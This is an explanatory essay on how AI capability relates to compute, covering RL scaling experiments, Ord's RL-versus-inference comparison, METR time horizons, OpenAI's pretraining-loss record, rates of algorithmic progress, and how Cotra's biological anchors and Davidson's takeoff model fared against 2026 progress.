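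One cause is interference, which Zheng and colleagues also saw in Craftax, where agents lost one skill as they learned another. Even in the easier set, some problems ended with a pass rate near zero, although the base model had solved each of them at least 30 per cent of the time. More attempts per problem spread the improvement more evenly. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 per problem, with a fixed batch size.

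A curve may therefore flatten because the budget was divided poorly or there were too few problems, rather than because the model reached a limit. Choosing a unit of compute is also difficult here. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues counted attempts rather than FLOP because the FLOP per attempt depends on the length of the model's answers, and nobody can reliably predict how long those will become during RL.

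### Sigmoid or straight line

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents RL curves with no visible ceiling. The model's pass rate on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, as did its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Accuracy on held-out problems also improved smoothly. The announcement gives no fitted values, so outsiders can't check how well the line predicts performance.

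Such a log-linear law has the form

$$R = R_0 + b \ln(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line starts from the base model's score. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The law must fail eventually, because no pass rate can exceed 100 per cent, but it may hold for a long way first. Shen and colleagues used it for this reason: most of their runs were too short to show where a ceiling might be.

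Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the two formulas directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 maths problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They also checked the predictions on public tests that differed from the training problems, which the earlier studies had not done.

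Over the first 200 steps, the formulas fitted about equally well. During the extra training, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The copy also trained on coding problems began to level off, and the sigmoid predicted it better on most of the tests. A modest change to the training problems therefore changed which formula worked. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. Scores on individual tests strayed further from the curves than the average score did.

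The maths-only copy's results on AIME 2024, a competition paper of 30 questions, show that doubling the compute is a weak test. The fitted constants imply the following scores.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 3,300 (about where the fit ends) | 33% | 33% |
| 6,600 (about where the test ends) | 35% | 37% |
| 33,000 | 36% | 46% |
| 66,000 | 36% | 50% |

At twice the fitted compute, the two formulas' predictions differ by less than one question out of 30, and at twenty times they differ by four. For a target of 50 per cent, the log-linear law predicts that about 66,000 GPU-hours are needed, while the sigmoid implies that no amount of compute would be enough, because its ceiling is 36.1 per cent. How well the formulas fitted the first 200 steps would have given a forecaster almost no basis for choosing between them.

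Ziheng Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the near-tie. In a simplified model of RL, in which training shifts a language model between ways of solving a problem, they prove that both formulas are close approximations over a short range of compute. Either formula should therefore fit a short run well, so a good fit there is no evidence about the long run.

The fitted ceilings are unreliable when a run stops early. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the sigmoid for the maths-only copy had a ceiling of 100 per cent and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times the length of the run. The ceiling for the other copy was 48.5 per cent. A model can also score above its RL ceiling if it is trained by other means. On AIME 2024, the two RL ceilings were 36 and 47 per cent, but the same base model scored 63 per cent after training to imitate a larger model's correct solutions.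 It also became much worse at coding after that training.

In experiments so far, a scaling law fitted to one recipe, one base model and one set of problems predicts the rest of that run fairly well, and sometimes the results of a larger model in the same family. A laboratory can use such a law to decide which run to continue. But estimating the compute for a general agent requires the constants for a combination of base model, recipe and range of tasks that nobody has yet tried, and changing each of these has shifted the constants by a large factor or the performance ceiling by many points.

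The biggest difference between these experiments and the training of general agents is in the tasks. Nearly all of the results come from problems that a model answers in one response and a program checks immediately, whereas an agent repairing software acts many times and uses tools. Khatri and colleagues left tasks of that kind to future work, as did Tan and colleagues, who expected tools to improve the scaling considerably. In the Berkeley experiments, after RL on the same maths problems, the Qwen model's score on a test of tool use fell from 31 to 23 per cent, while that of Google's Gemma 3 rose from 43 to 53 per cent, which is one reason not to assume that the maths results carry over to agents.

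## What the record of leading AI models shows

Leading AI companies train agents on long tasks with tools, and they use far more compute than the published experiments do, so their models could help show how general ability relates to compute. The relationship is hard to measure, though, because from one model to the next a company may change the base model, the data, the RL recipe, the amount of RL and the length of the answers, and it usually keeps the training compute secret.

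AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of OpenAI's models as modifications of one another in a family tree that the company doesn't disclose. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes one of the cleaner comparisons. GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL, though nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much, because o3 also reasons at length before it answers.

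Timing doesn't separate the causes either. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. But in a study of four measures of progress, Epoch AI points out that within a few months developers had increased RL, the length of the reasoning and the compute spent on each answer. One of the four measures, based on the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent RL training hasn't focused on. RL may therefore have helped most on the kinds of task developers trained for.

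### Ord's comparison of RL and inference

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare the benefits of RL compute with those of inference compute, which is the compute a model uses while answering. The first chart was released with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its two panels plot the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against RL compute and inference compute respectively. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but a later version with labels confirmed that both were logarithmic and covered a factor of about 100.

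With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times the RL compute, it rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. Since RL compute adds about half as much per tenfold increase, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times the RL compute.

Ord found the same slope in a chart from the launch of o3, where increasing RL by four orders of magnitude raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent. Token use also supports the slope indirectly. If ten times as much RL improves scores as much as roughly three times as much inference, then o3, which had about ten times the RL of o1, should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and it did. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on two other tests, but this is weaker support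 because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much RL GPT-5 received. Ord could say only that the result would fit another tenfold increase.

The comparison with pretraining is rougher. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord assumed that matching one such step would take about 1,000 times the inference compute, and therefore about a million times the RL compute. One of his two sources for the 1,000 is Jones's work on Hex, where ten times the training was worth about 15 times the search. At that rate, 100 times the training would be worth 225 times the search, and the increase in RL compute would be about 50,000 times instead of a million. The million is therefore best treated as a rough guess at how much more RL compute would be needed.

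Scaling up RL at first added little to total training compute, because RL started from so little. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of 9 per cent. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached that point in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL, and then an end to the easy gains. He expected further progress to come mostly from longer reasoning, which developers have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

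### How the forecast turned out

Progress didn't slow in 2026. One measure of it is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It is different from the horizon length of a learning algorithm. In January, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast that month, given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), was 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

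METR also studied progress inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

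Another explanation would be more consistent with Ord's view. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist asks whether both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale RL on reasoning, with Anthropic getting it later. If so, some of the progress in 2026 was the last jump or two that Ord had allowed for.

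Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled was a fair description of OpenAI at the time, but it did not stay true. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's published record as showing that its pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, and by a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

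Models also kept improving for reasons other than pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's pretraining loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So roughly half of the progress (interval 35 to 75 per cent) came from something other than better prediction of text. RL is the obvious candidate, but the release date also reflects better training examples, longer reasoning and imitation of stronger models.

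None of this refutes the exchange rate between RL and inference, since outsiders don't know how much RL the 2026 models received. The rate describes the methods behind o1 and o3, and Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that it would change with a better base model, because each tenfold increase in RL would then add more. The mistake was to infer from that rate that developers might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence.

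### Task length and training compute

A time horizon is expressed in units that people understand, so a forecaster might plot it against training compute and extrapolate to the compute needed for a month-long or year-long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the horizon is measured. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do them and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

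In 2025, one informal analysis combined these horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Task length grew as compute to the power 0.69, so ten times the compute went with tasks about five times as long. A fit to only four GPT models gave an exponent of 0.51, so ten times the compute went with tasks 3.2 times as long. To get from one-hour tasks to a working month of 167 hours, a developer would need about 1,600 times the compute under the first fit and 23,000 times under the second.

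Both exponents come from models from different years, so they reflect better training methods and other changes as well as more compute. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon.

This also helps to explain why task length correlated better with release date than with compute. Later models tended to have more compute, better algorithms, better data and more RL, while a compute figure measures only the first. The choice of models also affected the result, because the comparison covered mainly the best models of their time, whose compute and methods advanced together. If researchers trained models of many sizes with the same methods, compute would probably predict task length much better.

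The line's predictions were poor within a year. It implies that a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP would have a horizon of roughly half an hour, and that the 12-hour horizon METR measured for Opus 4.6 would require about $10^{28}$ FLOP. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. His statement doesn't name the models, but if Opus 4.6 was one of them, the line overestimated its training compute by a factor of more than 100.

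By then the analyst had stopped relying on the line, because Epoch AI lacked accurate compute figures for recent closed models. Another forecaster asked o3 to guess the missing numbers, but warned that this didn't really make sense. Even exact totals would not show how a developer divides compute between pretraining and RL. Two early reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had longer horizons than the line through the GPT models implied for their compute.

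Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An exponent fitted to models that were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range would overestimate gains on longer tasks.

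The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in these times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an exponent of 0.69, that is a factor of 3.3 in compute. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally doesn't affect their growth rate.

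METR's growth rate is therefore more reliable than its individual figures. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. The old trend was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold annual growth. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the update gave a doubling about every three and a half months for recent models, or 10-fold annual growth. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a forecaster of general agents would want more data in just that range. By November 2026, METR's researchers were warning that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure", a phrase from the full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

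### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has no such upper limit, and OpenAI published its own record of it in November 2026. The company used log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A fall of 0.1 means the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 10 per cent.

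*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the log-perplexity of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in the trend in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and by 17 per cent a year after it.

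Under a power law, even these small falls in loss can require much more compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss started at 1.0 and fell as compute grew, with the exponent of 0.05 found for text in 2020. A fall of 0.022 would then take 1.6 times the compute, and a fall of 0.156 about 30 times. OpenAI could have achieved these reductions by using more compute, better methods, or both. Its chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would have liked to see the same plot against training FLOP. Without that plot, the record isn't enough to tell whether the scaling law changed or OpenAI used more compute under the same law.

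The acceleration may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, while it also had plenty of unused computing capacity. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, close to the break in the trend, as two years of research coming to fruition. If this explanation is right, the rate of 0.156 a year would be a poor guide to the next few years, because the backlog can only be cleared once. gw presents this as the leading explanation but does not claim to be certain.

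Some of the drop might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He also reports Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The held-out text was all code, and recent models train on more code, which might explain part of the drop. Ivanov's results weigh against that explanation, at least for open models. Their losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and which of the three was used made little difference to the result.

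Broad capability indexes did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a December research note in which METR offers a possible explanation, though only as a hypothesis. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas most capability tests let a model write at length, so a model built on a worse base model could make up some of the difference by reasoning well. If the hypothesis is right, a sudden improvement in loss need not bring an equally sudden improvement in what agents can do.

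### How fast the required compute falls

Epoch AI describes algorithmic progress as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training compute. If a new method reaches the same capability as an old one with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is threefold. Effective compute combines growth in compute with algorithmic progress by multiplying actual compute by the total efficiency gain since a reference date.

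*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP today would take about $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ in two years. Kaplan, writing from inside Anthropic, also reported that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. Analysts who used those estimates would have credited compute with improvements that came from better methods.

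A controlled experiment gives a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and better model recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

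Part of the gap must come from what the experiment left out, including companies' private methods and all of RL. Scale also matters, because some improvements help more in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer was equivalent to using about 6 times the compute at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 28 times at $10^{17}$. An advantage that grows with scale increases the scaling law's exponent, in this case by at least a third, as well as improving the coefficient. Patel and Han add that model improvements mattered most for making very large runs possible, which a test at $10^{19}$ FLOP can't detect. Better data, however, may help small models more than large ones.

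As Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, the measured rate of progress therefore depends on the method of measurement. A researcher who tests each year's methods at one small scale will find slower progress than a company that tests them at the scale of its latest models. Over three years, sixfold annual gains cut the required compute by a factor of 216, while 1.9-fold gains cut it by a factor of about 7.

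Prices have fallen even faster than the training compute needed for a given level of performance, as estimated by Ho and colleagues. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found for Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This doesn't mean that training compute fell as much, because Roodman measured the cost of running a model. That cost falls when chips get cheaper, when developers accept smaller profits, or when they train a small model to imitate a large one, which someone still had to train first.

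| Quantity | Recent rate | What can move it besides better training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given capability | Falls about 6-fold a year | Errors in estimates of undisclosed compute |
| The same, for public methods at $10^{19}$ FLOP | Falls about 1.9-fold a year | The scale and the tests chosen |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls by about 0.156 a year | More compute, or training data closer to the test text |
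| Cost of a given benchmark score | Falls about 13-fold a year | Cheaper chips, smaller models, lower profit margins |
| METR's time horizon | Grows about 10-fold a year | More compute, more RL, the choice of tasks |

Only the first two rows directly measure how the compute requirement changes. A forecaster who applied the 13-fold figure to training would greatly overestimate how fast the requirement falls. Compute remains important even as the requirement falls, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies have to run many experiments to find better methods, and the total for the final training run doesn't include the compute for those experiments.

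## Forecasts built on an estimate of the compute required

Long before scaling laws, forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much compute advanced AI would need and when it would arrive. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

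In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. TAI here means a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra then estimated for each year the probability that a developer could pay for that compute.

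### Brain compute, model size and data

Cotra's main calculation starts with a rough estimate that the human brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Brains may be better designed than artificial neural networks, so Cotra assumes that the model needs ten times as much, or $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. For reading, that is three or four words.

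The next step is to estimate the number of parameters. Common types of network perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and a model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times per subjective second to match the speed of human speech and reactions. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per subjective second. Cotra uses about 30, which implies a model with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

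A scaling law then gives the amount of training data. The number of data points grows as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs 6.3 times as many. The full formula for training compute is

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha},$$

where $F$ is FLOP per subjective second, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points, with $K$ about 1,700 and $\alpha$ about 0.8. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point.

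With $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, the model needs about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ data points, or roughly two per parameter. If each takes 8.8 subjective hours (32,000 seconds), training takes

$$10^{16} \times 32{,}000 \times 6.5 \times 10^{14} \approx 2 \times 10^{35} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Cotra's own median for this case is lower, about $3 \times 10^{34}$, because the report draws each input from a range instead of using a single value. At the 2020 price of about $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, nobody could afford either amount of compute. Karnofsky's summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, put the cost at around a million trillion dollars, much more than the world's total wealth.

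The same formula gives a smaller estimate that is easier to compare with real systems. Cotra considered a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, and assumed at least 3 billion parameters, $10^{11}$ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. Training it would take about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or $200 million, and Cotra thought this cost would explain why nobody had trained such a model. DeepMind's AdA later learned new XLand tasks within a few trials with at most 265 million parameters, though those tasks are much simpler than a typical video game.

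### Effective horizon length

Cotra defines the effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process to tell whether a small change to it has improved or worsened its performance. A model that predicts text can be checked against the next word almost at once, while the consequences of a decision made in running a company may take years to appear. Cotra called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in the neural-network estimates, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

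The case for a long horizon rests on an analogy with evolution. Cotra expected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and thought existing training algorithms were too inefficient to teach it skills that way directly. Training would therefore have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Natural selection gave animals this ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. A developer might likewise need to give two models months of subjective experience to tell which one learns better.

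Cotra also gives several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward an action because they expect it to work out well, without waiting for the result. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long arguments. Some long-term behaviour is also simple enough to learn from a few examples. In one illustration, an agent has to learn to control a complicated body and then walk left for 10,000 steps to earn its reward. Learning to walk takes a great many short examples, but learning to keep going left takes only a few long ones, so the average horizon could be close to one step.

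A model learns many skills at once, so its average horizon depends on how much of its training each timescale needs. Suppose the timescales run from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) in tenfold steps. A fraction $q$ of the training data goes to the shortest, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on, with the remainder going to the longest. Cotra calculated an average horizon of 4.4 years for $q = 0.2$ and 15 minutes for $q = 0.8$. The compute requirements for these two guesses differ by a factor of about 150,000, and there is little evidence for either.

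Hilton and colleagues' experiments suggest that multiplying all the data by $H$ can overstate the requirement, since only part of the data they needed grew with the horizon, though their task involved no exploration. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* questions whether the horizon is a good basis for forecasting, because even expert teams have measured scaling exponents wrongly and measuring a task's horizon is at least as difficult. Pretraining adds to the difficulty, because if a model learns nearly everything from predicting text and then needs only a little practice on long tasks, its average horizon is short, however long the tasks are.

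### The six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and added three other ways of estimating the compute required. Each of these six hypotheses is called a biological anchor.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
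| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million), with a horizon of 1 to 32 years | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
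| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies $10^{15}$ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, which gives only $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm. If $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second, their nervous systems would have performed about $10^{41}$ FLOP over $10^{16}$ seconds of evolution.

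Cotra then ruled out requirements below $10^{23}$ FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to $10^{27}$, because some company would probably have made a transformative model already if a training run of $10^{23}$ FLOP had been enough. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's. The weights are judgements, and Cotra acknowledged that they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person.

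The combined distribution spans over 20 orders of magnitude. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praised the report as the most useful of its kind, but doubted that such a wide distribution should reduce anyone's uncertainty about timelines by much.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when a developer could afford the training run. Epoch AI's visual summary of the report lists the assumptions for the years after 2025. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of compute halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

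If growth is steady, a simple formula gives the waiting time:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{orders of magnitude still to go}}{\log_{10}(\text{yearly growth in effective compute})}.$$

Cotra's projections start in 2025 with a budget of $1 billion, which buys $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar. The medium-horizon median of $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP is 7.9 orders of magnitude higher. The three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, so the training run becomes affordable after about 20 years, around 2045.

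The full model gives a later median, 2052, because it also includes anchors that require more compute and the limits on growth. It puts the probability of transformative AI at about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* shows that the results varied widely across settings Cotra considered reasonable. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2 per cent with conservative settings, 18 per cent with Cotra's best guesses and 45 per cent with aggressive settings.

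Forecasters can agree about the trends and still disagree about dates. In XPT, a forecasting tournament, skilled forecasters predicted some of the trends that Cotra's model uses as inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their answers into the model and got a probability of about 35 per cent that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. When asked directly, the median forecaster in this group gave 3.75 per cent. They presumably disagreed with Cotra about how much compute is required, or did not believe that enough compute would lead to transformative AI.

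### Davidson's model

In Cotra's model, AI does not affect how fast algorithms improve. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model in which AI speeds up its own development. Davidson's model takes the compute requirement for full automation from the biological anchors, then adds a gap in effective compute between systems that can do 20 per cent of tasks and systems that can do all of them. His central estimate for this gap was four orders of magnitude.

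As AI crosses the gap, it does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. But further improvements also become harder to find, which slows that growth. According to the AI Futures model's description of earlier work, Davidson's preferred settings gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. GATE, a later Epoch AI model built on the same principle, gives 2034.

### How the forecasts turned out

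In 2026, AI progress was well ahead of both Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) examines why, using John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model, which compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements of what happened.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
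| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to gain 12 orders of magnitude | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |

The middle of Cotra's distribution is roughly twelve orders of magnitude above the compute used to train GPT-3, which was about $10^{23}$ FLOP. The forecast column shows faster growth than the 2.5-fold rate used above, probably because Cotra expected spending to grow rapidly before 2025 and more slowly afterwards.

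Most of the error came from algorithmic progress. Correcting only that row of the table gives effective compute growth of about 8.3-fold a year and a wait of 13.1 years. Correcting only physical compute gives 4.7-fold and 17.9 years.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition. It found that by 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less training compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly, as they could for an image test. Progress turned out to be faster than the study's rate, not slower. Alexander explains that methods improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress had received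 less attention than any other part of the model.

Alexander concludes that the anchors were not the problem. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the anchors that require the least and the most compute roughly cancel out. Alexander adds that Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it.

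Crox's calculation does not fully support this conclusion, because Crox changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and used this to lower the compute needed for full automation from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, while the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032.

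Other evidence also suggests that the requirement was too high. Kaplan reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, that equals at most $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP with 2020 methods. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it equals at most about $5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. Both figures are below the short-horizon median and thousands of times below the medium-horizon one. These models aren't transformative in Cotra's sense, but some advanced the frontier when AI could already complete tasks that take people 12 hours or more.

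Cotra's effective horizon measures how much experience is needed to tell whether a change to a model has helped, while METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a person. A model that learns mostly from predicting text can have a short effective horizon and still complete tasks that take a person a day. Its success on long tasks is therefore evidence for the "seconds" anchor, or at least not evidence against it, though Alexander treats that anchor as ruled out because AI progressed beyond tasks that take people seconds and did not become transformative.

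### The main objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the whole method was flawed. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to discover a fundamentally different way of building AI long before they could afford Cotra's training run. That would make the estimate irrelevant, much as knowing a steam engine's power would hardly have helped anyone predict when people would fly.

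Cotra's defenders replied that a better method would only bring the date forward. Training one enormous model by brute force is an unusually wasteful way to build AI, so the time when it becomes affordable can serve as a rough latest date. Karnofsky defended the report on these grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms. The bound holds only if brute force would eventually work. As Karnofsky had noted in the earlier summary, developers also need a way to let a model attempt the important tasks a huge number of times, which money for compute does not guarantee.

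No new method has replaced large neural networks trained with ever more effective compute. RL on long reasoning sped up progress from 2024, but Alexander considers this too small a change to count as the shift Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky did better on the date. He had argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s because either existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would find new ones. Progress with existing methods has so far made the 2050s look too late.

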